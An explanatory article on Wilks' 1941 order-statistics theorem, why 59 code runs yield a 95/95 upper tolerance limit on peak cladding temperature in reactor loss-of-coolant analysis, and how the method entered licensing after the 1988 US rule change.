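# Wilks' order statistics and the 59-run rule for 95/95 tolerance limits

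## What a 95/95 limit means in accident simulation

A tolerance limit is a number, computed from a random sample, that bounds a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Engineers use such limits when they can examine only a few cases out of many. The standard version in reactor safety analysis is the 95/95 limit. At least 95% of the possible outcomes of an accident should lie below this limit, and the method used to compute it should achieve this in at least 95% of samples.

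The outcomes are the results that a computer code would give if analysts could run it for every plausible condition of the plant, not the outcomes of real accidents. Since analysts cannot do this, they run the code a limited number of times, commonly 59. This number is based on a theorem that the American statistician Samuel Wilks proved in 1941.

### The accident and its temperature limit

These reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from their fuel, which consists of uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If a pipe breaks, the water flowing past these tubes escapes. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stops, so each reactor has an emergency core cooling system to inject more water. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power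 reactors*, defines a loss-of-coolant accident as a hypothetical accident in which coolant leaves through broken pipes faster than the plant's makeup system can replace it. The definition covers breaks up to and including a complete break of the largest pipe, with water escaping from both ends.

In a large break, the pressure collapses, much of the water flashes to steam, and the cladding heats up until the injected water covers the fuel again. Peak cladding temperature is the highest temperature that any point of the cladding reaches during the accident. Under the US rule, its calculated value must not exceed 2200 °F (1204 °C). Such a regulatory limit on a computed safety quantity is called an acceptance criterion. The same rule also limits cladding oxidation and hydrogen production.

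The cladding temperature limit matters because hot zirconium reacts with steam and gives off heat. If the reaction releases heat faster than the surroundings can remove it, the metal gets hotter, oxygen diffuses into it faster, and the reaction speeds up further, so the temperature runs away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, described this danger in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature* (2021), its denial of two petitions that called the limit too lax. The NRC staff found no evidence of such a runaway below 2200 °F under loss-of-coolant conditions. In one disputed experiment, they judged that excessive heating began above 2420 °F (1327 °C).

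According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, regulators developed the limit as a stand-in for whether the core keeps a shape that water can still cool, which is harder to calculate. The limit was not originally meant to guard against a runaway. It was still in the rule in July 2026, when the NRC proposed, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to let plants use alternatives to prescriptive acceptance criteria.

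### From one calculation to a distribution

Engineers can't test the limit by breaking pipes in a working power station, so the evidence comes largely from simulation. Codes such as the NRC's TRACE divide the plant into small volumes and advance through the accident in short time steps, recalculating pressures, flows and temperatures at each one. These codes are deterministic. Mendizábal and Pelayo (2008), of Spain's nuclear regulator, explain in *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the “Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty” Methodologies* that the codes contain no random number generator, and that two calculations with the same input give the same result.

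Nobody knows the exact inputs to the simulation. Some vary from one day, or one manufactured part, to the next. Others have a single true value that has been measured only roughly, and the equations contain constants that researchers tuned to experiments. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) listed 46 uncertain inputs for a small pipe break in a generic 1000-megawatt reactor. The break could measure 3 to 8 inches. Safety injection could start after 15 to 27 seconds, and the main coolant pumps could stop at any point in the ten minutes after the reactor shut down. A coefficient governing how fast water leaves the break ranged from about 0.75 to 1.25.

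To carry these uncertainties through to the result, analysts give each important input a probability distribution. For each run, they draw a new value for every input, respecting any dependence between inputs, then run the code with those values and record the peak cladding temperature. The code is still deterministic, so its output varies only because its inputs do. The recorded temperatures are a sample from the distribution of temperatures that the code could produce, and they form a simple random sample if analysts draw each set of inputs independently of the others and from the same distributions.

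Analyses of this accident typically search for the break size and position that give the highest temperature, hold them fixed, and draw only the remaining inputs at random, as Mendizábal Sanz (2024) notes in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*. They also assume the failure of whichever single safety component would do the most harm.

Drawing random numbers takes almost no computing, and most of the effort goes into the runs, because each one simulates the whole plant, volume by volume and step by step, through the entire accident. Yu and colleagues made only 59 runs for each of three arrangements of the injection pumps, 177 in all, specifically to save computing. (They chose their inputs by Latin hypercube sampling, a stratified scheme, so theirs was not strictly a simple random sample.) With a very fast code, analysts could make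 enough runs to know the distribution closely, and they would not need most of the statistics below.

An older, conservative approach uses no distributions. Analysts set the influential inputs to pessimistic values, use pessimistic models, and compare the result, often from a single run, with the limit. This is simple but leaves the size of the safety margin unknown, and Mendizábal Sanz warns that in a strongly nonlinear code the worst inputs do not always combine to give the worst output. Best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU) analysis instead uses a realistic code and calculates the uncertainty in its results explicitly, so analysts can state a probability for the margin. US rules have allowed either approach since an amendment of September 1988, but a realistic analysis must show "a high level of probability" of meeting the criteria. The two approaches differ a little less than their labels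 suggest because, as Mendizábal and Pelayo point out, the "realistic" method also starts from a deliberately severe accident.

### Ten temperatures and three different limits

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies, so 95% of possible outcomes fall below the 95% quantile. The coverage of a limit is the share of possible outcomes that lies within it. The exceedance probability is the chance that a run with randomly drawn inputs breaks an acceptance criterion. For a single temperature limit, an exceedance probability below 5% is equivalent to a 95% quantile below 1204 °C. All three terms describe the full distribution, but analysts see only a sample from it.

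Suppose that ten runs give these peak cladding temperatures, invented for the purpose and sorted by size, in °C:

842, 871, 889, 903, 918, 934, 951, 972, 1004, 1046

Each value in the sorted list is an order statistic, identified by its rank. The largest here is 1046 °C and the second largest is 1004 °C. Safety analysts count from the top when they use an order statistic as an upper limit, so a first-order limit is the largest value in the sample and a second-order limit is the second largest.

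The ten values have a mean of 933 °C and a standard deviation, s, of about 62 °C. If we assume for now that the full distribution is normal, standard formulas give three upper limits, each labeled "95%".

| What the limit bounds | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of all possible outcomes | 933 + 1.833 × s/√10 | 969 °C |
| The result of the next run | 933 + 1.833 × s × √(1 + 1/10) | 1053 °C |
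| At least 95% of all possible outcomes | 933 + 2.911 × s | 1114 °C |

The first figure is the upper end of a one-sided confidence interval for the mean. It describes the centre of the distribution, so an analyst can learn almost nothing from it about dangerous outcomes. Three of the ten runs already lie above it, and with more runs it would approach the mean.

A prediction limit, the second figure, concerns one further run. If many analysts each made ten runs, computed this limit and then made an eleventh run, the eleventh would fall below the limit in 95% of cases. This 95% is an average over all the analysts' samples. Some analysts' limits would cover 99% of outcomes, while those of a sizeable minority would cover less than 95%.

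A tolerance limit does not allow that trade, because it must cover at least 95% of outcomes in at least 95% of samples. With only ten runs, it therefore has to be much higher than the prediction limit. It is also an upper confidence limit for the 95% quantile, which means the analyst does not know the quantile and reports a value that probably lies above it. As the number of runs grows, both limits approach the true quantile. Mendizábal Sanz argues that a regulator has good reason to ask for the tolerance limit, mainly because it is generally more cautious.

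The normal distribution was assumed for convenience, though, and the physics doesn't guarantee it. Without that assumption, the largest of the ten values, 1046 °C, can still serve as a limit. Each of eleven independent runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the next run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the first ten, whatever the shape of the distribution. The largest of ten runs therefore works as a prediction limit about 91% of the time. It is much less reliable as a tolerance limit because, by Wilks' theorem, it covers at least 95% of outcomes in only about 40% of samples.

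### What each 95 refers to

The first 95 in 95/95 is the coverage, a share of possible outcomes. The second is the confidence, a share of repeated samples. (Some authors, Mendizábal and Pelayo among them, write the confidence first, which is harmless as long as both numbers are 95.) In symbols, if Y is the temperature from a random run and U is the limit computed from a sample, the requirement is

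Pr{ Pr(Y < U) ≥ 0.95 } ≥ 0.95

The inner probability is taken over the possible outcomes of the accident, with U held constant. The outer probability is taken over the samples that analysts might have drawn, each of which would have given a different U.

If a hundred teams used the same code and input distributions but drew their own random inputs, they would report different limits. On average, at least 95 of those limits would lie at or above the true 95% quantile. No team could tell from its own runs whether its limit was below that quantile. If a team's limit is below 1204 °C, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes meet the temperature criterion.

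In a 95/95 limit, the first 95% is the share of outcomes the limit is meant to cover. The second is the confidence, which in the statistics used here is how often the method produces a limit with that coverage over many samples. Once a team has made its runs, its limit either covers 95% of outcomes or does not, so the confidence is not a probability about one particular plant. Shortening the result to "a 95% chance that the reactor is safe" treats it as one and also drops one of the two numbers. Multiplying them to get about 90% does not fix this, because the two percentages measure different things.

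The 95% coverage assumes that the accident has happened, so it is not the probability that the reactor is safe. Serious pipe breaks are rare, and a plant may never have one, so the yearly risk of overheated fuel is far below 5%. Even if the accident happens, the 5% of outcomes outside the coverage may exceed the tolerance limit and still meet the criterion by staying below 1204 °C. Mendizábal and Pelayo also describe safety limits as deliberately low estimates of the point at which damage begins.

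There is an error in the other direction too, and it seems to me the more worrying one for anyone relying on the number.

A 95/95 statement describes the code's output. A real accident would differ from the simulation by the model's error. If the code predicts temperatures that are too low, or if analysts have set an input's range too narrowly, the limit can be too low no matter how many runs they make. The second 95, the confidence level, accounts only for the random variation in a finite sample.

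Analysts can at least control that luck by doing more runs. Ten runs are too few for the largest value to serve as a 95/95 limit, and thousands of runs with a full reactor code take more computing time than most analysts have. How many runs do they need if they assume nothing about the shape of the distribution?

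## Wilks' theorem of 1941 and why 59 runs are enough

Manufacturers faced this question before reactor engineers did. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded statistical control of manufacturing in the 1920s. Manufacturers already set tolerances on their parts, a smallest and a largest acceptable size, and rejected any part outside that range. Shewhart wanted a statistical counterpart, a pair of tolerance limits computed from a sample of the product.

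He set the limits on his own control charts three standard deviations either side of the mean, because that distance balanced the cost of false alarms against the cost of missed faults. The share of product inside these limits depends on how the measurements are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of them lie inside. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the most anyone can guarantee is 89%, and even that requires the exact mean and standard deviation of the whole output, which no factory has.

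Samuel Wilks got to know Shewhart's work during a fellowship year at Columbia University in 1931–1932. By 1941 he was teaching at Princeton and editing the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, which published his six-page paper "Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits" that March. He wrote it "in response to a need expressed by Shewhart", according to Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008). Mosteller (1964), in *Samuel S. Wilks*, also credits his interest in order statistics. Wilks' solution sorts the sample and, if there are enough observations, uses two of the observed values as the limits. A factory needs both limits, but reactor analysts need only the upper one, which makes the derivation shorter.

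### From one run to 59

Call the true 95% quantile of peak cladding temperature q. Nobody knows its value, and the argument doesn't need it.

One run with randomly drawn inputs gives a temperature below q with probability 0.95, because that is what a 95% quantile means. Two independent runs both fall below q with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. All N runs fall below it with probability 0.95^N. When that happens, the largest value in the sample is also below q, so it covers less than 95% of outcomes and fails as a limit. In every other case at least one run has reached q, the largest value is at or above q, and the limit does its job. The confidence is therefore 1 − 0.95^N or, for any coverage γ,

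confidence = 1 − γ^N

The confidence is 40% with 10 runs, 79% with 30, 94.9% with 58, just short of the required 95%, and 95.15% with 59. Solving for N directly gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4, which analysts round up to 59.

On average, about three of the 59 runs exceed q, since 5% of 59 is 2.95. The rule requires only one run above q, and a sample of 59 contains none in 4.85% of cases.

Rounding up to 59 runs raises the confidence only slightly above 95%, but the excess can be larger at other sample sizes. Suppose a team has computing time for 80 runs. If it reports the largest value, its confidence is 98.3%, more than the required 95%. If it reports the second largest, the confidence drops to 91.4%, which is too low, and the sorted list has no value between the two. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) counts this as a major limitation of the method, because the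 limits are often more extreme than the stated confidence requires. A team can mostly avoid the problem by choosing the number of runs to suit the formula.

### Why the shape and the number of inputs drop out

The derivation used one fact about the distribution, that 95% of it lies below the 95% quantile. This is true of any continuous distribution, whether symmetric, skewed or two-humped. A slightly longer proof, which Pál and Makai (2002) apply to accident codes in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, shows why the distribution's shape doesn't affect the result.

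Let the distribution function F(y) be the share of possible outcomes at or below y. We then replace each temperature in the sample with its value of F, so a temperature with 97% of possible outcomes at or below it becomes 0.97. The new numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For instance, a run's number is below 0.3 when its temperature is below the 30% quantile, which happens in 30% of runs, and the same holds for any other value. Since F rises with temperature, the hottest run has the largest number, and this number is the coverage of the limit.

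The coverage of the largest temperature therefore has the same distribution as the largest of N uniform random numbers, regardless of the physics of the cladding and steam. The largest of N uniform numbers is below γ only if all of them are, which has probability γ^N, as before. Analysts can't carry out the replacement because they don't know F, but the proof only requires that F exists.

The shape of the distribution still affects how high the limit is in degrees. If the upper tail is long, the largest of 59 temperatures may lie far above q, which makes the limit valid but very pessimistic.

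For a similar reason, the required number of runs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain. Pál and Makai treat the code as a black box, and the theorem applies to the distribution of its output. Yu and colleagues varied 46 inputs. Testing every combination of just a low and a high value for each would take 2^46 runs, about 70 trillion.

Random sampling avoids that explosion in the number of runs because it gives a weaker guarantee. If a combination of inputs that leads to very high temperatures has a 1% chance of occurring, 59 runs will miss it 55% of the time. The 95/95 statement can still be correct, because it allows up to 5% of outcomes to fall outside the limit. The 59 runs also give little information about which of the 46 inputs drives the temperature up.

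The method's main attraction is that the shape of the distribution and the number of inputs don't matter. The runs must still form a simple random sample, because the derivation multiplies 0.95 by itself N times. O'Reilly's *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals*, a textbook chapter, calls random sampling the important assumption behind all such limits. Descriptions of the method sometimes overstate its generality. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019), which uses the formula to decide how many waste samples to measure, praises it on the ground "that no hypothesis is required".

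In medicine the assumption often fails. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) deals with prevalent cohorts, groups of patients who already have a disease when a study recruits them. Long survivors are over-represented in such a group, so its largest survival time doesn't describe all patients in the way Wilks' formula assumes. Code analysts have less trouble with the assumption because a random number generator picks their inputs. They lose independence only through their own choices, such as using stratified sampling or discarding runs that crashed.

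### Limits on both sides

Wilks' theorem applies to any pair of order statistics. If we sort N values from a continuous distribution and take the r-th and s-th smallest as lower and upper limits, the coverage between them varies from sample to sample and follows a beta distribution with parameters s − r and N − s + r + 1. A beta distribution with parameters a and b has a probability density proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1) for x between 0 and 1.

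The two parameters count blocks of outcomes. N runs divide the range of possible outcomes into N + 1 blocks: one below the smallest run, one above the largest, and the rest between neighbouring runs. The first parameter is the number of blocks inside the limits, and the second is the number outside. The blocks may differ greatly in width when measured in degrees, but the shares of outcomes they contain are statistically interchangeable, including those of the two open-ended blocks.

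We can use a circle to see why all the blocks have the same average size. If we scatter N + 1 points at random around a circle of circumference 1 and cut it at one of them, the other N points become uniform random numbers on a line from 0 to 1, like the transformed temperatures. The N + 1 arcs between neighboring points all have the same average length, including the two that end up at the ends of the line. Each block therefore holds 1/(N + 1) of the outcomes on average, or 1.7% with 59 runs.

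An upper limit at the largest run leaves one block outside, and the beta distribution with parameters N and 1 gives back the formula 1 − γ^N. If the smallest and largest runs serve as a two-sided limit, two blocks are outside, and the formula becomes

confidence = 1 − Nγ^(N−1) + (N − 1)γ^N

A two-sided 95/95 limit takes 93 runs, because at 95% coverage 92 runs give 94.8% confidence and 93 give 95.002%. The blocks are interchangeable, so the two outside the limits can both be at the top instead of one at each end. A one-sided upper limit of second order, set at the second-largest value, therefore also takes 93 runs.

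We can use that last fact to check the figure of 93 runs without the beta distribution. The second-largest of 93 runs falls below q if at most one run reaches q. The probability that no run reaches q is 0.95^93, or 0.85%, and the probability that exactly one does is 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92, or 4.15%. These add up to 5.00%.

Choosing a two-sided limit thus raises the number of runs by more than half. The temperature criterion sets only an upper limit, and Mendizábal Sanz notes that the same is true of single acceptance criteria in reactor accident analysis generally, so safety analysts rarely have a reason to use a two-sided limit. He also distinguishes the 93-run interval from the stricter equal-tailed interval. The 93-run interval contains 95% of outcomes in total, but the other 5% may lie mostly on one side. An equal-tailed interval must enclose both the 2.5% and the 97.5% quantiles, which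 takes 146 runs.

Mendizábal Sanz also describes a way to get a two-sided interval with 60 runs instead of 93. Before looking at the sample, the analyst picks a central value, usually the result of one extra run with every input at its nominal setting. The analyst then makes 59 random runs and records how far each result lies from that value, whether above or below. Only an upper limit on this distance is needed, so the largest of the 59 distances is a one-sided 95/95 limit. The interval that extends this far above and below the central value is therefore a two-sided 95/95 interval for the temperature. It may be wider than the 93-run interval, especially if the code is so nonlinear that the nominal result is far from the middle of the distribution.

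A manufacturer about to ship a batch may need a limit for the next hundred items rather than for everything the process could ever make. Wilks handled this case in a second paper in 1942. Mosteller gives the example that, in 95% of cases, at least 93 of the next 100 items from a population will exceed the smallest value in a sample of 50 from it. (This 93 is unrelated to the 93 runs above.) For an unlimited population, the corresponding figure is 94.2%. The figure for the next hundred is slightly lower because those hundred are themselves subject to chance. Reactor work uses the 1941 version, which applies to an unlimited population, because analysts could in principle keep drawing inputs for a code forever.

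### Sample sizes for other levels

To find a first-order, one-sided sample size, divide the logarithm of 1 minus the confidence by the logarithm of the coverage, then round up.

| Coverage | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the coverage takes more extra runs than raising the confidence. Going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the number of runs from 59 to 90, while going from 95% to 99% coverage increases it from 59 to 299. Confidence rises quickly because each extra run multiplies the chance of failure by γ. Higher coverage leaves a smaller share of outcomes uncovered, and the number of runs needed to produce one of those outcomes grows in inverse proportion to that share. At 95% confidence, the number of runs is roughly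 3 divided by the uncovered share, which gives 60 for a share of 5% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

Users of the formula sometimes misread it. *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* gives five as the number of samples needed to bound the median with 90% confidence. Four are enough, because the chance that all four fall below the median is 1 in 16, which gives 93.75% confidence. A fifth sample raises the confidence to 96.9%. Each sample of radioactive waste requires drilling and laboratory work, so taking one fewer is worthwhile.

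Only the one-sided, first-order case is this easy. With two or more blocks outside the limits, N appears in several terms and must be found by trial and error. In 1944 the statisticians Henry Scheffé and John Tukey published an approximation that needed only a printed table of the chi-square distribution. *Order statistics*, Wilks' 1948 survey of the field, lists their one-page note. Worked by hand, the approximation gives 58.4 for the upper limit, which matches the exact answer to one decimal place, and 93.0 for the two-sided limit.

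Four years later, Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, printed graphs that let an engineer read off the coverage for any sample of up to 500, at confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99%. The curves depended only on the number of blocks outside the limits, so the same ones worked for one-sided and two-sided limits. They also worked for samples in which each item has two measurements, a case Abraham Wald had first treated in 1943. Root-finding software has since made both the approximation and the graphs unnecessary.

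### Which limits work for every distribution

In 1944 the mathematician Herbert Robbins proved that a limit must be an order statistic if its coverage is to have the same probability distribution whatever population the sample comes from. Pál and Makai cite this result in support of the method.

If an analyst records the logarithm of each temperature instead of the temperature itself, the hottest run is still the hottest, and a limit set there covers the same outcomes. But the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a different temperature from the original mean. A limit calculated from the mean and standard deviation, or from any other measure that uses distances between values, will therefore cover different shares of differently shaped populations.

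The effect can be large. For 59 runs from a normal distribution, the 95/95 limit is the mean plus about 2.03 standard deviations. If the outcomes actually follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the 95% quantile is 2.00 standard deviations above the mean, only slightly below the formula's 2.03. Sampling error then puts the limit below the quantile in roughly half of all samples, although the analyst expects this in only 5%.

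Robbins' result is narrower than it may sound. It doesn't rule out other safe limits. The largest run plus 10 °C, for example, also covers at least 95% of outcomes in at least 95% of samples, for every distribution. But its exact confidence depends on how many outcomes fall within those 10 degrees, which nobody knows. The O'Reilly chapter uses the same distinction to separate "distribution-free" procedures from merely "nonparametric" ones. An analyst can compute either kind without knowing the distribution, but only a distribution-free procedure has statistical properties, such as its confidence, that also don't depend on the distribution. (Mendizábal Sanz, like many engineers, uses the two words interchangeably.)

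Wilks' 1941 paper also solved the problem for normal distributions and compared the efficiency of this solution with that of the distribution-free one. The 95% quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. With 59 runs, the normal formula puts the limit at about 2.03 standard deviations on average, while the largest of the 59 results averages about 2.3. An analyst who has good evidence of normality can therefore claim a wider safety margin from the same runs, but the limit will be too low if the assumption is wrong.

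The early proofs also assumed a smooth distribution, in which no single value occurs more than a negligible share of the time. Simulated accidents can break this assumption. For example, if a tenth of the runs start at the same cladding temperature and never exceed it, their peak temperatures are all equal. Scheffé and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, removed the difficulty in two stages. They first showed that the limits require a continuous distribution function but not a continuous density, so the density can have sharp corners and jumps. They then modified the limits to hold for any distribution.

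When outcomes can tie, coverage depends on whether outcomes equal to the limit count as covered. Suppose 10% of outcomes share the highest possible temperature. A sample of 59 will almost certainly include one of them, so this temperature becomes the limit. Only 90% of outcomes lie strictly below it, short of the required 95%. But a safety analyst cares about whether outcomes exceed the limit, and none do.

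If outcomes equal to the limit count as covered, ties cannot lower the confidence. Let q now be the lowest temperature with at least 95% of outcomes at or below it. A single run falls strictly below q with probability at most 0.95, so all N runs do so with probability at most 0.95^N. Otherwise, the largest run covers at least 95% of outcomes. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), which connects Wilks' limits with a way of putting error bounds on machine-learning predictions, gives the general result. The probability of reaching any given level of coverage is at least the value given by the beta distribution, and equals it if ties never occur. The 59-run rule therefore still holds when runs can tie, and its confidence may then exceed 95.15%.

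### Counting exceedances instead

A team can also use its 59 runs without sorting them, by counting how many temperatures exceed the 1204 °C criterion. If each run has probability p of exceeding the criterion, the chance that N independent runs all stay within it is (1 − p)^N.

C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published exact confidence limits for an unknown probability of this kind in 1934, seven years before Wilks' paper. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Pearson and Wilks had written a paper together in London in 1932, with a worked example based on Shewhart's data.

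The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which a count as low as the one observed would have a probability of only 5%. Any larger p would make the result even more surprising, so the method rejects it. With no exceedances, the bound solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The bound is 5.03% for 58 runs and 4.95% for 59, so 59 is again the smallest number that works. The two results must agree because this is Wilks' equation with 1 − p in place of γ. If one of the 59 runs exceeds the criterion, the bound rises to 7.8% and the team can't claim 95/95.

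The two procedures also agree on every sample, because the largest of 59 temperatures is below 1204 °C exactly when none of the 59 exceeds it. The agreement holds for higher orders and larger counts because an identity links the binomial distribution of counts to the beta distribution of coverage. MIT's *Order Statistics, Quantiles, and Sample Quantiles* (2015) uses this identity to derive the distribution of every order statistic. Mendizábal Sanz calls the two approaches duals and says that each method of one kind yields a method of the other. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) likewise treats finding an upper bound on a quantile as equivalent to bounding the risk that contamination exceeds a threshold.

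Checking this with statistical software may give a different answer, because many programs report a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval by default, with 2.5% reserved for each side. For 0 exceedances in 59 runs, the upper end of that interval is 6.1%. The one-sided bound is relevant here because the concern is only that an accident could be worse than expected.

Counting exceedances doesn't show how far the runs fall below the criterion. With a criterion of 1204 °C, a sample with a highest temperature of 900 °C and one with a highest temperature of 1190 °C both contain no exceedances, so both give a bound of 4.95%. Sorting the runs shows margins of 304 and 14 degrees. The largest run can also be used to check other criteria. In the 95.15% of samples where it reaches q, every threshold above it has an exceedance probability of at most 5%. If a regulator later tightens the criterion to 1100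 °C, the team can compare the new figure with its old limit without repeating the runs. Counting is better when there is nothing to sort, for example when a test records only whether a valve opened.

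## How the 59-run method entered reactor licensing after 1989

Factories could use Wilks' limits starting in 1941, but US reactor owners had no use for them until the NRC changed its rule on emergency core cooling. The original rule of January 1974 came with Appendix K, a list of models and assumptions that every calculation had to include. Later research showed that the cladding in a real accident would stay much cooler than Appendix K calculations predicted. According to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the calculations restricted how some plants could operate and took up engineers' time with assumptions they knew to be unphysical. An interim policy of 1983 let applicants use many realistic models but kept the appendix's legally required features.

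### What the 1988 rule left open

The NRC published its revision of section 50.46 of Title 10 on 16 September 1988, and it took effect on 17 October, according to the Federal Register notice (1988). Histories sometimes give 1989 instead. Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, dates the first proposal for uncertainty analysis in licensing to 1989, when the NRC issued its guide to the new rule.

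Applicants who did not want a realistic analysis could keep using Appendix K indefinitely, as 17 of the 21 commenters on that question had recommended. One critic objected that the change served only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and can shrink when research reduces that uncertainty. Glaeser reports that realistic analyses showed significant margins to the temperature limit, and that many utilities then applied to run their reactors at higher power.

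The NRC's rule did not quantify the "high level of probability" that a realistic analysis must show. It also did not specify whether this probability had to account for sampling error in a small sample. A commissioner had asked for comments on writing an explicit degree of conservatism into the rule, but the NRC decided against it because the aim was a realistic calculation. In the preamble, the NRC accepted an estimate of the 95% quantile as adequate and conceded that the calculations were too complex for fully rigorous mathematics.

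Regulatory Guide 1.157, issued in May 1989, repeated the 95% figure. The NRC staff chose it mainly for consistency, because they had already accepted it for other thermal limits. The guide is not binding, and applicants may propose other methods.

In its method, the analyst chooses a distribution for the peak cladding temperature, justifies the choice, estimates the mean and standard deviation, and treats those estimates as exact. If the distribution is normal, the limit is the mean plus two standard deviations. The 95% quantile lies only 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and the extra margin is meant to cover doubt about the distribution. The NRC noted that confidence levels "are not required by the above approach", although other techniques might need them.

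Wilks' method is one of those techniques. His formula requires both a coverage and a confidence level to determine the number of runs. At 95% coverage, one run is enough for 5% confidence, while 95% confidence requires 59. The US rule and guide do not prescribe the 95% confidence level that leads to 59 runs. For normally distributed results, the choice makes little practical difference, because a normal 95/95 limit from 59 runs lies about 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, very close to the guide's two.

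Some other regulators do state the confidence level. Under a Finnish guide, a realistic analysis is acceptable if there is a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the result stays within the limit. MDEP's *Technical report on regulatory requirements and practices for uncertainty evaluations*, from a group of national regulators that compare their reviews of new reactor designs, recommends the same probability and confidence level for analyses that use a statistical tolerance limit.

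The US rule may soon change. In 2025 the NRC denied Ralph Meyer's 2022 petition to amend section 50.46. Its broader proposal of July 2026 would allow alternatives to the prescriptive criteria. The proposal is one result of an executive order of May 2025, and Power Magazine counted 17 measures in it. According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the proposal also absorbed an earlier rulemaking on fuels with higher enrichment. That schedule, dated February, listed the final rule for 23 November 2026, but it also listed the proposal for 20 April, about ten weeks before the NRC issued it.

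### From a fitted formula to a random sample

The NRC developed its own 14-step method, Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), to show that an uncertainty calculation was feasible and to check what applicants submitted. Experts ranked the physical phenomena by importance so the analysis could concentrate on a few inputs. Analysts then fitted a quick-to-compute formula, called a response surface, to a limited number of code runs and used it to calculate the spread of peak cladding temperatures.

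When the rule came out, this method was unfinished. Two groups of reviewers had commented on it, generally favourably. But nobody had yet applied it to a small break or to the stage of a large break when water covers the core again, and some reviewers doubted that anyone could.

Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a German organisation for reactor safety research, removed the fitted formula from the calculation. It ran the original code on a simple random sample of inputs, varying all the uncertain inputs at once, and applied Wilks' rule to the results. Because the number of runs no longer depended on the number of inputs, analysts did not need experts to shorten the list first. They could instead use the finished runs to calculate which inputs had influenced the temperature most. Expert ranking takes many hours of staff time and is very costly, according to *Main Results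 of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011).

Accounts disagree on whether GRS began this work in the late 1980s or in the 1990s. At least one early date looks like a misprint. Pourgol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh (2013), in *An Integrated Approach for Characterization of Uncertainty*, date the GRS analyses for an international comparison of methods to 1988, but the comparison itself to 1998. The order of events is clearer. Glaeser, who worked at GRS, lists the GRS method as the first to use order statistics for this purpose. The NRC licensed a method from the fuel supplier AREVA in 2003 and one from Westinghouse, called ASTRUM, in 2004.

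Siemens took a rival approach, estimating its code's error by comparing calculated results with experimental measurements, and used it to license the Angra-2 reactor in Brazil. When Siemens sought US approval, the NRC was concerned that errors inside the code might cancel out in the experiments and asked the company to carry uncertainties through from the inputs. By 2010, seven countries used realistic analysis with an uncertainty calculation in licensing, and four of them (the United States, South Korea, Lithuania and Spain) relied on order statistics. Germany, where the method originated, was still preparing to use such analyses.

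GRS also tested a common compromise, in which analysts combine a realistic code with pessimistic values for a few important inputs. For a large break in a 1300-megawatt German reactor, this calculation gave a higher peak temperature than the 95/95 limit, as intended, but at some other times in the accident its temperature was below the limit at that moment. The pessimistic inputs did not account for uncertainty in the code's own models, and analysts could not safely assume that they covered that uncertainty throughout the accident.

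### A licensing calculation, step by step

Analysts specify the accident scenario before sampling begins. Kloos and Pointner (2016), in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, describe one for a German reactor with a thermal power of 3850 megawatts. A main coolant pipe breaks completely and the plant loses its outside power supply. A valve in the broken loop fails, and one of the accumulators, the pressurised tanks that should inject water, is out of service for maintenance.

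The next step is to list the uncertain inputs and give each a range and a distribution. The organisers of an OECD comparison recommended 20 inputs to the teams analysing a large break at the Zion plant in the United States. The following six are examples.

| Input | Range around the nominal value | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power before the accident | ±2% | Normal |
| Power after shutdown | ±8% | Normal |
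| Heat conductivity of the fuel | ±10% below 2000 K, ±20% above | Normal |
| Pressure in the containment building | ±15% | Uniform |
| Temperature of the accumulator water | ±10 °C | Normal |
| Friction in the accumulator pipe | Half to double | Log-normal |

Analysts must justify these choices, mostly from experiments and from experience checking the code against them. Glaeser considers the ranges much more important than the shapes of the distributions. The Zion list contained few uncertainties in the code's models, and teams were expected to add their own.

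Before any runs, the team fixes the order of the limit and the sample size. With 59 runs it uses the largest value, and with 93 the second largest. Glaeser and colleagues advise 150 to 200 runs if the limit may come close to the criterion, because a larger sample gives a more precise result.

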